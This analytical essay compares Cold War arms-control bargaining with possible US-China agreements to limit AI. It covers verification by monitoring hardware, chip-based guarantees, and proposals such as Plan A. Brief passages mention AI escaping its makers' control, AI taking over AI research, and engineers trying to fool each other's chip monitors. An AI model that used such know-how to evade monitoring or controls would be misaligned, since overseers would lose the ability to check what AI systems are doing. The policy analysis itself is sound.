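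By the early 1960s both sides had hydrogen bombs, and their tests were spreading radioactive fallout over their own people. Talks on banning all tests had stalled over inspections. Instruments couldn't always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to visit at least seven suspicious sites in the Soviet Union each year. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, regarded inspectors as spies. He offered three visits, and complained that an American negotiator had led him to think this would be enough. Neither side took what looks like the obvious compromise of five, so the disagreement was probably not only about the number. President Kennedy also had reason to doubt that the Senate would approve a complete ban on any terms.

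After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, fear of a shared danger led the United States and the Soviet Union to a quick agreement that didn't require either side to admit inspectors or give up a weapon. In July 1963, American, Soviet and British negotiators finished the Limited Test Ban Treaty in less than two weeks. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, all of which a country could detect from outside, but set aside the harder problem of underground tests, which it allowed to continue. Fallout dropped sharply, but the arms race didn't slow down, and both superpowers carried out most of their nuclear tests after 1963.

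### Two agreements of 1972

In 1967 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that building defences against missiles would only make the other side build more missiles. Kosygin was indignant because he thought defending one's own people was plainly moral. Five years later the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which allowed each side only two defended sites with 100 interceptors each. Soviet leaders may have come to accept McNamara's reasoning, but they also had a simpler motive, since the Americans were likely to build better defences than the Soviet Union could.

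On the same day, the two governments signed SALT I, which froze the number of missile submarines and held land-based launchers for long-range missiles at about 1,050 for the United States and 1,600 for the Soviet Union. Without the two agreements, each side would have kept building where it was stronger. Instead, Moscow got limits on American defences in exchange for stopping a build-up that was overtaking Washington's. Each side used its own satellites to check compliance and promised not to interfere with the other's.

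Satellite photos could show how many silos a country had, but not how many warheads each missile carried. The United States was about to fit several separately aimed warheads to each of its missiles. In 1970 it proposed a ban on testing and deploying such missiles, with on-site inspections, which would have left it the only country with a tested design. The Soviet Union, which had not yet tested any, proposed a ban on producing and deploying them that would still have allowed tests, so it could have caught up. Neither government pushed hard for a compromise, and SALT I did not limit multiple warheads.

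The United States then replaced 550 single-warhead missiles with the three-warhead Minuteman III, which gave it 1,100 more warheads without adding launchers. The American lead lasted about five years, until the Soviet Union followed in the mid-1970s with bigger missiles that could carry more warheads each. Those missiles worried American officials for the next decade. Henry Kissinger, who had overseen the talks for President Nixon, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about the consequences of multiple warheads.

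The Biological Weapons Convention, also from 1972, banned countries from developing, producing or stockpiling germ weapons but did not provide for inspections. Nixon had already ended the American programme in 1969, partly because nuclear weapons made it unnecessary and partly because germ weapons might help poorer countries threaten the United States. The Americans would have had no such weapons even without a treaty, so they had little reason to hold out for inspections.

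The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, then expanded its own programme behind a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed tainted meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, admitted to it in 1992. Some Soviet officials reportedly assumed that the Americans were cheating too. Cheating is the expected outcome of a prisoner's dilemma when neither player can see what the other is doing. The United States came to little harm because it could still deter an attack with nuclear weapons, a protection that the victim of a broken AI treaty might not have.

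### What kept Reykjavik from succeeding

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a medium-range missile that could hit any city in Western Europe. The United States responded in late 1983 with cruise missiles and the Pershing II, which could reach Soviet territory within minutes. Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks in Geneva. Without a deal, both sides would still have these missiles, and the United States would keep developing the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's plan for a shield against long-range missiles.

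Each government went to the Reykjavik summit of October 1986 with a poor idea of what the other wanted. The best record is *The Reykjavik File*, a collection of Soviet and American documents edited by Savranskaya and Blanton (2006). On 4 October Gorbachev told his staff to prepare a position with "breakthrough potential" that took American interests into account. That day, an expert on the Soviet Union at Reagan's National Security Council predicted that Gorbachev would be "coy" and that Reagan would have to draw him out. Outside the government, Weinrod and Tsypkin (1986), in *The Dangers of Overselling the Mini-Summit*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, thought Gorbachev had changed only the presentation of Soviet policy.

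Gorbachev arrived in Reykjavik with an offer to halve both sides' long-range weapons and remove all medium-range missiles from Europe, if both sides stayed in the ABM Treaty for ten years. Over two days the leaders went on to discuss abolishing nuclear weapons altogether. The National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting* records Reagan's last offer, which kept the ten years but allowed each side to continue the research, development and testing "permitted by the ABM Treaty". Gorbachev wanted to confine SDI tests to the laboratory.

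Reagan saw the shield as insurance, like keeping gas masks after a ban on chemical weapons. Gorbachev complained that this was the tenth time Reagan had made the comparison. Gorbachev feared that the shield would let the United States strike first. Reagan offered to share the technology, but Gorbachev replied that the Americans wouldn't even share milking machines. Georgy Arbatov, a member of the Soviet delegation, told the American negotiators that the US proposal required "an exceptional level of trust".

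The remaining gap was small enough to close within weeks. On 30 October the Soviet leadership discussed allowing tests in the air and on the ground but not in space, and Savranskaya and Blanton think Gorbachev had by then largely accepted Reagan's formula. But it was too late, because the Iran-Contra scandal was about to weaken Reagan and remove the aides who had supported his ideas.

An agreement between the two men might also have failed in Washington. The American military chiefs objected that giving up ballistic missiles would mean spending far more on conventional forces, and a directive that Reagan signed on 3 November left out the abolition of all nuclear weapons. There may have been a bargaining zone between the two leaders but not between their governments.

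### How the INF Treaty became acceptable

At Reykjavik, Gorbachev had insisted on a single package, with no missile cuts unless SDI was also limited. The Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, reconsidered this on 26 February 1987, according to the minutes in the National Security Archive's *On Soviet-American Relations and Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Armaments*. Gromyko suggested taking the SS-20 missiles out of the package, and another member, Yegor Ligachev, argued that Soviet defences would be no weaker without them. Gorbachev at first wanted to keep the missiles to delay SDI. When the defence minister raised British and French nuclear weapons, Gorbachev told him, "There will be no war with Britain or France. It is not possible." By the end of the meeting he had agreed to "untie the package".

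A country's beliefs about the other side's intentions affect how much it values its own weapons, so a change in those beliefs can open a bargaining zone even if neither arsenal changes. Suppose Soviet leaders valued the removal of the American missiles at 3. If they thought their SS-20s protected them against an attack from Western Europe, and valued that protection at 5, a treaty removing both would leave them worse off by 2. Once they were sure that no attack was coming, they would lose almost nothing by giving up the SS-20s, and the same treaty would be worth nearly 3 to them.

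The bargaining was still hard. Edward Rowny, one of Reagan's arms control advisers, recalled that 36 issues remained open five weeks before the leaders were due to meet in Washington. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty there on 8 December 1987. Under the treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States destroyed 846. Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, call it a "hugely unequal agreement" that Soviet leaders nevertheless saw as in their interest. Gorbachev even gave up the Oka, one of his army's most advanced missiles.

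Under the INF Treaty, each superpower for the first time let the other's inspectors watch its missiles being destroyed and stay outside one of its factories. During the talks, the Soviet side proposed even more intrusive inspections than those in the treaty, according to the National Security Archive (2019). *The INF Treaty and the Washington Summit* (National Security Archive, 2007) reports that Jack Matlock, the US ambassador in Moscow, thought the new Soviet attitude to inspections became a symbol of growing trust. Inspections had been an obstacle since 1946 and became acceptable when Soviet leaders stopped seeing them mainly as a way for an enemy to choose its targets.

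### Two leaders who changed their view of the enemy

Reagan changed his mind before Gorbachev took office. In his memoirs he recalled being surprised to learn, during his first three years as president, that many Soviet leaders genuinely feared an American attack. He had assumed they knew the United States would never strike first. In a January 1984 speech, he stressed the two peoples' shared interests and invited Moscow to resume talks.

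Reagan made a narrow change in his approach when he began to treat Soviet leaders as frightened as well as hostile, which gave him something to offer them. He did not think he was reversing his policy. Fischer argues in *Nuclear Abolitionism, the Strategic Defense Initiative, and the 1987 Intermediate Nuclear Forces* that Reagan saw the largest peacetime build-up in American history as perfectly consistent with nuclear disarmament. He also still did not believe that the Soviet Union kept its promises. The U.S. Department of State's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, which Reagan issued, lists four reports to Congress between 1984 and 1985 on Soviet violations of arms control agreements.

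The Soviet military had begun to change its thinking even earlier. Soviet plans for a war in Europe assumed that the army would advance 150 kilometres a day. Savranskaya and Blanton describe studies from 1968 and 1972 in which the General Staff's researchers found that the army could not advance even 50 kilometres across a nuclear battlefield, and that most of the soldiers would die of radiation poisoning. Communist doctrine required plans that ended in victory, so the planners kept this conclusion to themselves for more than a decade. In 1985 some of the same officers secretly drafted the proposal to abolish nuclear weapons that Gorbachev announced the following January.

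Gorbachev, too, learned from their meetings. He had seen Reagan as a spokesman for the American arms industry, but after their first summit, in Geneva in November 1985, he began to see him as a president who answered to voters and sincerely wanted to abolish nuclear weapons. In January 1986, his adviser Anatoly Chernyaev wrote in his diary that Gorbachev was ready to take the risk of ending the arms race because he had recognised that "no one will attack us even if we disarm totally".

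Neither man became optimistic about the rivalry itself. In the February 1987 meeting, Gorbachev told his colleagues that the United States was interested only in power and that "competition will continue in any case". When he signed an unequal treaty ten months later, he still did not believe that the two countries' interests were the same.

### Whether economic weakness forced the change

The rival explanation is that the Soviet Union could no longer afford the arms race, and that its leaders would have had to give way whatever they thought of Reagan. Some of the best evidence for this comes from Gorbachev. Before Reykjavik he warned the Politburo that a new stage of the competition would be "beyond our strength", according to Chernyaev's notes, which Holloway cites in *The Soviet Preparation for Reykjavik*. He also called the arms race a burden that was "overloading our economy", according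 to minutes that National Review quotes from *Der Spiegel*. According to one document that Holloway published, Soviet research on space-based missile defence was four to five years behind American research, partly because Soviet computers and sensors were worse.

On 14 October, two days after the summit, Gorbachev told the same Politburo almost the opposite. According to minutes published by the National Security Archive, he said the Americans were wrong to think that an arms race could exhaust the Soviet Union. He also accused Reagan of having "a caveman outlook", although on the flight home he had told his aides that the summit had made him more optimistic. Before the summit he needed his colleagues to approve concessions, and afterwards he needed to show them that he hadn't been soft, so even the secret minutes record what he wanted them to hear.

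The main problem with a purely economic explanation is timing. Soviet growth had been slowing since the 1970s, yet Gorbachev's predecessors responded to Reagan's build-up by hardening their position. Anatoly Dobrynin, the long-serving Soviet ambassador in Washington, thought American belligerence had produced the opposite of what Washington intended. Economic pressure also explains the INF Treaty less well than it explains the package Gorbachev gave up to get it. Medium-range missiles were a small part of Soviet military spending, and the treaty left the United States free to continue SDI, the program Gorbachev had most feared he couldn't afford to compete with. By then his scientists had told him that the Soviet Union could defeat a shield cheaply with decoys and extra warheads.

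Some Americans credit the treaty to their own country's firmness. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, stresses that the Soviet Union accepted it only after the United States had put its own missiles in Europe, and Rowny credited "six years of firmness and patience". They are right about the terms, because Moscow would have had nothing to gain by removing the SS-20s if the Pershings had not been there. But when the Pershings arrived in 1983, the Soviet Union first responded by ending negotiations. The institute's account also includes a change of Soviet leadership, so firmness alone doesn't explain why the treaty came in 1987.

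Chernyaev's diary records both the economic motive and the change of belief. Right after writing that nobody would attack, he added that the country had to be freed from the burden of the arms race to recover. Economic weakness gave Soviet leaders a reason to want a way out of the race, and their new view of the danger made it seem safe to accept unequal cuts and foreign inspectors. A poor state that still expected an attack would have more reason to keep its missiles, as North Korea has done through far worse hardship.

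It is harder to say how much depended on Gorbachev himself. The arsenals and the economy did not change when he took office, but the Politburo already knew the country was in trouble when it chose him. Gromyko, who had defended the old policy for decades as foreign minister, had come to regard the SS-20 missiles as a major error. Another leader might therefore have traded them away eventually. But Gorbachev went much further than the officers who drafted his abolition plan had intended, and without him the Soviet Union would probably have held out for more equal terms.

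The historians who stress learning also rely on limited evidence. Much of the Soviet material came from Chernyaev, Gorbachev's loyal aide. The General Staff's archives are still closed, and they may show that the military had other reasons for agreeing.

### What is left of the treaties

The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002. In August 2019 it left the INF Treaty over a Russian missile that it said broke the treaty's limits. That left New START, signed in 2010, as the last treaty restricting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads, counting each bomber as one warhead, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed.

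In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for another year after the treaty expired, but without verification (Federation of American Scientists, *The Aftermath*). President Trump called this a good idea but never formally replied, and the treaty ended on 5 February 2026. Six days later Russia's foreign minister promised to respect the limits for as long as the United States did. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that American officials want a new treaty to count Russia's short-range nuclear weapons, which New START left out, and to include China, whose arsenal is growing quickly. China refuses to join disarmament talks at this stage and wants the United States and Russia to make cuts first.

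Adding a third country can make demands for parity incompatible. If the United States insisted on as many warheads as Russia and China combined, and Russia insisted on as many as the United States, both demands could be met only if China had none. All three would have to accept something other than simple parity.

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 Geneva statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", but set out no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Trump said that China had offered to stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons. Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first, which may leave a little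 more room to negotiate.

The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the leaders gave no timetable. Daryl Kimball points out in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that the five original nuclear powers have held such a dialogue since 2010 without tangible results. The only replacement for New START is a conditional promise from Russia, and no inspectors check whether Russia keeps it.

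### Which view fits which case

| Case | Could both sides gain? | What decided the outcome | Closest view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Doubtful | Who would give up an advantage first | Zero-sum rivalry |
| Limited Test Ban, 1963 | Yes | Fear of fallout and war, and a ban that needed no inspectors | Shared danger |
| SALT I and ABM, 1972 | Yes | A trade between defences and missile numbers | Dispute over terms |
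| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Yes | The Soviet Union could cheat unseen | Failure of enforcement |
| Reykjavik, 1986 | For the leaders, yes | Where the United States could test SDI | Dispute over terms |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Yes | A new Soviet view of the threat | Shared danger, after beliefs changed |
| End of New START, 2026 | Probably | Which weapons and countries to count | Dispute over terms |

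From the 1950s onwards, both governments knew that a nuclear war would ruin them, yet they signed some agreements and failed to reach others. The danger was constant, so it can't explain the difference. But each side's ability to check the other, the side a particular deal favoured, and leaders' beliefs about their rival's intentions all varied. Most of the cases after 1946 support Fearon's view that terms and enforcement are the usual obstacles. Rivalry was also constant, but it limited what the two sides could agree on without preventing every deal.

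### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, compares the Cold War interest in preventing an accidental launch with today's interest in keeping advanced AI from behaving in ways its makers did not intend. The comparison works best for accidents. Werbach notes that many other dangerous uses of AI, such as finding unknown security flaws to exploit, have military value, and neither country is likely to give them up.

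A limit on AI chips could have the same result as SALT I, which capped missile launchers but let both sides put more warheads on each missile. Each side could use better software to get more out of its permitted chips, and the other would find this as hard to detect as extra warheads inside a missile. For research that needs little computing power, the Biological Weapons Convention is the more worrying precedent, because the Soviet Union was able to hide a banned programme in ordinary laboratories for nearly 20 years.

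The two superpowers also owned nearly all the weapons they were negotiating about. By contrast, private companies build the leading AI systems, and some of them publish their models. Werbach also doubts that the United States and China will remain the only two powers that matter. The trouble over China's place in a successor to New START suggests how much harder a third party can make negotiations.

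AI also changes faster. The SALT I talks lasted two and a half years, long enough for the United States to go from testing multiple warheads to deploying them, and the INF Treaty came six years after the first talks on medium-range missiles. If talks on AI took as long, the draft agreement could describe systems nobody used any more. The American lead in AI models might be easier to trade away because it is short, so there is less to lose. But the United States kept multiple warheads, where it led, out of SALT I even though it should have expected the Soviet Union to catch up.

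The Soviet Union's own officers, first of all, changed its thinking about nuclear war, by testing their plans and finding that they didn't work. A government that doubts foreign warnings about AI might likewise believe its own engineers, but it would have to let them report bad news. The Soviet planners waited more than ten years for a leader who wanted to hear it.

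## Whether a deal's terms can leave both sides better off

Whether a deal leaves both sides better off partly depends on which issues governments negotiate together, who compensates whom and how each side checks that the other complies. Governments can choose these terms, but they can't easily change how much they fear each other. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, reached their 1972 agreements by trading limits on defences for limits on missiles.

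### Trading one issue for another

As with Schelling's two goods, states A and B can both gain by trading concessions on issues that they value differently. Suppose A values getting its way on the first issue at 2 and on the second at 8, while B values them at 8 and 2. If they split both issues evenly, each state gets 5, but if B gets its way on the first and A on the second, each gets 8.

Suppose, as an invented example, that A is the United States and B is China. The first issue is whether the United States keeps its controls on chip exports, and the second is whether foreign inspectors may enter Chinese AI laboratories. Without a deal, the United States keeps its controls and China keeps inspectors out. Each gets its way on the issue it cares about less, which is worth 2 to it. In a full swap, the United States would lift its controls and China would admit inspectors, and each would get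 8.

American officials may value the chip controls more than inspections in China. Suppose the controls are worth 12 to the United States and the inspections 8. Lifting all the controls in exchange for inspections would leave it worse off. If it lifted half, it would lose 6 and gain 8, while China would gain 4 from the extra chips and lose 2 by admitting inspectors. Each side would come out 2 ahead, so concern for relative gains shouldn't block this deal. Lifting any share between a quarter and two-thirds would help both. No swap would work if the United States valued the controls at least four times as much as the inspections.

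A partial relaxation of U.S. chip export controls is plausible. In January 2026, the Trump administration approved limited exports to China of the H200, one of Nvidia's most powerful AI chips, according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*. The United States can't offer to relax controls as part of a deal if it has already relaxed them before talks begin.

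### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 combined a trade threat with side payments. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Members first agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs over about a decade, and later agreed to end it.

A country could have stayed out of the Montreal Protocol, let the others repair the ozone layer, and sold CFCs to anyone who still wanted them. The treaty therefore made members stop trading CFCs with non-members, and stop importing goods from them that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. As more countries joined, those who stayed out had more trade to lose. Suppose staying out saves a country 4 units, but loses it 10 if all its trading partners are members, and proportionally less if only some are. The country does better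 by staying out while members account for less than 40% of its trade, and by joining once they account for more. The trade rules gave countries a reason to join if they expected enough others to do so, much as in a stag hunt.

Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply, but China and India still refused to sign. In 1990 the richer members agreed to a fund that would cover poorer members' extra costs of switching to other chemicals. They promised $160 million for the first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and by 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the treaty.

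The richer countries could afford to be generous. American officials had estimated that the treaty would bring the United States more than $3.5 trillion in benefits at a cost of about $21 billion, and that cutting CFCs would pay even if the United States did it alone. Scientists could also detect cheating by measuring the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had risen. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions then fell.

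A similar AI treaty could deny advanced chips to countries that stayed out, since only a few companies can make them. This might persuade third countries to join, but it would put little new pressure on China, because the United States already restricts China's supply. To induce China to join, the United States would have to offer to end those restrictions. Secret training runs would also be hard to detect, because no test comparable to air sampling would reveal them.

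### Reactors in return for restraint

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 offered technology instead of money. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes how the offer got into the treaty. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology to states that lacked it. Other governments objected that this would permanently divide the world into nuclear haves and have-nots. The superpowers most needed the signatures of several of these governments, because American intelligence had judged in 1958 that they could build a bomb within ten years.

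The superpowers began revising the draft Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the second half of 1967. Under Article III, states without nuclear weapons would let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they were not building any, but the checks were not to hamper their economic development. Article IV committed all members to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge for peaceful uses. The treaty also called for the nuclear powers to give up their arsenals eventually. Civil technology was worth a lot to countries that lacked it, and sharing it was less of a sacrifice for the superpowers than letting more countries build bombs.

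About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have. Stafford and Trager attribute this partly to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and partly to the protection that nuclear powers promised their allies. The historian Dane Swango has argued that the treaty was not really a bargain over technology, because the United States was not committed to helping every country that gave up nuclear weapons and was willing to help some that never signed. But he accepts that other countries demanded something in return for signing.

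The technology also helped some countries towards a bomb. India used a reactor supplied by Canada to make plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974. Stafford and Trager cite several studies that found countries receiving civil nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons, though one of the studies also found that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely. After India's test, most major suppliers helped only countries that had joined agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons. There is stronger evidence that the offer persuaded countries to sign the treaty than that it kept them from building bombs, and scholars still debate whether the IAEA system has done more harm than good, according to *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology*.

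### Sharing discoveries to end a race

When neither side trusts the other, they can make the exchange in instalments. Suppose each side has something that it values at 6 and the other values at 10. If they exchange everything at once, a side that is cheated loses 6. If they exchange in ten equal steps, it loses only 0.6 before it can stop. A side that withholds one instalment saves 0.6 but gives up a net gain of 0.4 on each remaining step, so cheating is worthwhile only in the last two steps. As in other repeated games, the exchange is safer if it has no known last step.

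Stafford and Trager model an open-ended exchange of this kind between two states researching AI, one of which is ahead. In each period, a state can pay 1 to do research, which may produce a useful discovery or cause an accident that harms both states. Any discovery may be "transformative AI", which ends the race, rewards the winner and harms the loser. Under the deal, the laggard stops its research, and whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, which keeps the gap between them constant. If either state breaks the deal, both race.

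In the main numerical example, each shared discovery lowers the leader's payoff by 0.45 a period and raises the laggard's by the same amount, so the sharing itself is zero-sum. The joint gain comes from closing the laggard's laboratories. The laggard saves 1 a period on research, and each state avoids accidents that would reduce its payoff by an average of 0.25. The leader also becomes certain to win.

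The deal works only when the laggard is two discoveries behind. A laggard that is one behind would rather try to overtake, and a leader that is three or more ahead feels safe enough to stop sharing. High stakes can help, because they give the leader more reason to offer a deal to a rival that might catch up. When Stafford and Trager lowered the loser's harm in their model from 4 per period to 1, the leader refused to share at any gap.

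Paying the laggard to stop its research can fail where sharing discoveries with it would work. Once the laggard stops, the leader pulls further ahead each year, and when the laggard can no longer catch up, the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal. Sharing discoveries keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its word. In other cases, payments work and sharing doesn't.

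Some of these deals hold even without verification. In one version of the model, the leader can't see whether the laggard is doing secret research. The laggard may still comply if transformative AI is probably far off or accidents are likely, because it already receives discoveries from the leader and an accident would reveal its secret research. In another version, the laggard can't see what the leader has discovered, so the leader hands over one discovery at regular intervals. That deal can collapse if the leader has the bad luck to make no discovery in time. Stafford and Trager did not test a deal in which neither side could see what the other was doing.

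The model fits the fear that China or the United States will win the race better than it fits the fear of losing control of AI. In the model, transformative AI poses no danger to its owner, and the leader keeps trying to build it. The laggard has to accept losing in exchange for benefits that stop growing once the race ends. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, expects AI to take over AI research by the end of 2028, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. If he is right, the laggard would have little time to benefit.

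### What a rival could check

An agreement to limit AI would probably need more verification than a deal to share discoveries. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) estimated which agreements states could already check and which they could check after five years of serious effort.

| Agreement | In 2025 | After five years' work |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
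| Share AI chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect AI emergencies and respond to them | No | Maybe |
| Regulate what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Harack and colleagues propose adding monitoring hardware to show what a data centre's chips are doing. A separate data centre, which both sides had inspected, would analyse the results without revealing either side's secrets. Harack and colleagues think this could be ready within a few years, even if developers could spread training over many small sites. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) estimates that similar equipment would take one to two years to develop.

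Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose building the checks into the chips. A tamper-resistant processor could report what a chip was doing, or make it refuse to train a banned model. Aarne and Petrie think reporting would probably make a deal more stable than refusal would. If the chips enforced the restrictions, a state that secretly found a way around them could race while its rival's chips were still locked. With reporting alone, the rival could respond at once. They doubt that existing commercial designs are secure enough for two hostile governments to trust. Inspectors would also have to watch the factories. If they tested one chip in 1,000, they would have a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 doctored ones.

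Aarne and Petrie also calculate when a state would keep such a deal. Let the deal be worth 1 to each side, and let both defeat and catastrophe be worth 0. If W is the value of winning a race, d is the chance that racing ends in catastrophe, and p is the chance that the first side to cheat wins, a state keeps the deal when

W × (1 − d) × p < 1.

With W at 1.5 and d at 10%, cheating is worthwhile only if it gives the cheater at least a 74% chance of winning. With W at 2, the threshold falls to 56%. Fast detection helps by keeping the cheater's chance of winning close to 50%.

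A leader might have an 80% chance of winning even if nobody cheated. With W at 1.5 and d at 10%, racing would be worth 1.08 to the leader, so it would refuse an equal deal worth 1. Racing would be worth only 0.27 to the laggard, so the laggard could offer the leader a concession worth between 0.08 and 0.73, and both would be better off than if they raced. The real range is probably narrower, because most governments would rather lose to a rival than suffer a catastrophe. If defeat were worth 0.5, the range would be 0.17 to 0.37.

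### What the main proposals offer each side

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes how the United States and China could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. It calls this "Plan A" because it is a recommendation, not a prediction. The two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips and move nearly all existing ones into data centres that both could audit. They would then raise the permitted level of AI at the same pace. *Introducing Plan A*, whose author helped write the scenario, reports an estimate that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. A secret project using the rest would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage.

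Under Plan A, American companies would have to publish how they train their models. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that this would be "a serious concession to China". In return, the United States would lock in its lead in computing power. Kokotajlo has no firm view on the exact terms and expects "horse trading".

Other proposals offer different trades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting dangerous advances while letting people keep using current AI. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) calls for narrow talks on how to test models for extreme risks.

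| Proposal | What the leader gets | What the laggard gets | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware guarantees (Aarne and Petrie) | Proof that its rival is not training banned models | Possibly access to the leader's models, or a veto over new ones | Need more secure chips |
| Plan A (AI Futures Project) | A lasting lead in computing power | The leader's training methods and time to catch up | Need one to two years' work |
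| Halt (Scher and colleagues) | Less danger from its own AI and its rival's | The same, and a leader that stops advancing | Need ways to monitor how chips are used |
| Testing talks (Singer) | Less risk from its rival's models | Better ways to test its own | Few needed |

Several of these plans include sharing the benefits of AI. Plan A would offer other countries data centres on their territory, access to advanced AI and a share of the wealth it creates. Aarne and Petrie suggest that leading states could share their best models, perhaps at a market price.

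The terms that make Plan A attractive to Beijing may make it unacceptable to Washington. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that Washington would probably reject a deal that helped Chinese companies catch up, while Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American advantage as containment. Friedman is right that better inspections can't make such terms acceptable to the side that objects to them. But a lead in computing power can be larger or smaller, so the two governments could bargain over its size.

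It is less clear that either government wants to start. Kokotajlo thinks Chinese leaders probably believe their position will improve with time, and that they might change their minds if they came to fear losing control of AI or realised they could not catch up. He guesses that the United States is less likely than China to want a deal, because it is ahead. He and his colleagues put the chance of something like Plan A at 5% to 20%.

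### Hold-ups and stronger rivals

Combining issues gives each side more ways to hold up a deal. Singer thinks the United States should reject any trade of "chips for safety", and Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends keeping export controls out of talks on risk. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* reports that unrelated disputes have derailed earlier talks between the two countries. If China could get chips by promising to test its models, it would also have a reason to delay tests it would otherwise run for its own protection. Singer notes that Shanghai AI Lab already tests for extreme risks.

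This is a good argument against offering concessions in exchange for precautions that benefit whoever takes them. It's a weaker argument against trading concessions for inspections or limits on training, which China has little reason to accept without getting something in return. The two governments could discuss testing separately and save the trades for measures that require a real sacrifice.

A deal can also create new opportunities for blackmail. During a long slowdown, the United States and China would both keep building data centres, so a race that would have taken a year in 2029 might take only a month in 2033. Kokotajlo therefore wants each side to be able to destroy the other's new data centres if the deal collapses. Chips could stop working unless they regularly received a code from the rival country. Alternatively, the United States could build its new data centres in Mongolia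 and China could build its own in Canada, where the other side could seize them with less risk of a world war.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, objects that this arrangement would put each economy at its rival's mercy without any procedure for settling disputes. If China depended less on AI chips, it might gain by destroying both sides' data centres. Experts might disagree about whether a training run was dangerous, whereas radar can show that a country has launched missiles. One of Plan A's authors replied that even this loose arrangement would be better than the present situation and invited suggestions for a better procedure, but that doesn't remove the danger of blackmail.

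Aarne and Petrie face a similar problem, because any state whose approval the chips needed could threaten to withhold it and disable the whole system. One of their remedies is a basic set of permitted uses that no government could block. A state could then stop its rival's research without shutting down the rival's hospitals and banks. They admit this would be very hard to build into early versions of the chips. They also suggest a veto could be useful, because it would give the lagging state a way to demand a share of the benefits.

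The other main objection is that sharing technology strengthens a rival, as India's use of its reactor showed. AI may be an even harder case, because the same methods can improve both medical and military models. The leader can reduce the risk by sharing only older discoveries, or by letting the laggard use a model without learning how it works. But if the leader can cut off access at any time, the laggard may not value the offer much. Aarne and Petrie suggest running the model on the laggard's own chips, with protections that stop the laggard from copying it or removing its safeguards. The laggard could then use the model privately without the leader being able to take it back, though this too would require chips that both sides trusted.

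Engineers could test such chips before either government gave anything up. In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) point to the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. Two years later, both countries ratified a treaty they had signed in 1974 to limit the size of underground tests. American and Chinese engineers could begin with a few dozen chips running harmless programs, and each team could try to fool the other's monitors.

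## What the US-China talks on AI show

The United States and China have not announced any joint experiment of this kind. Since 2024 their leaders have agreed to discuss AI, to warn each other about AI incidents, and to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons. They have not agreed to limit anything either country is building.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

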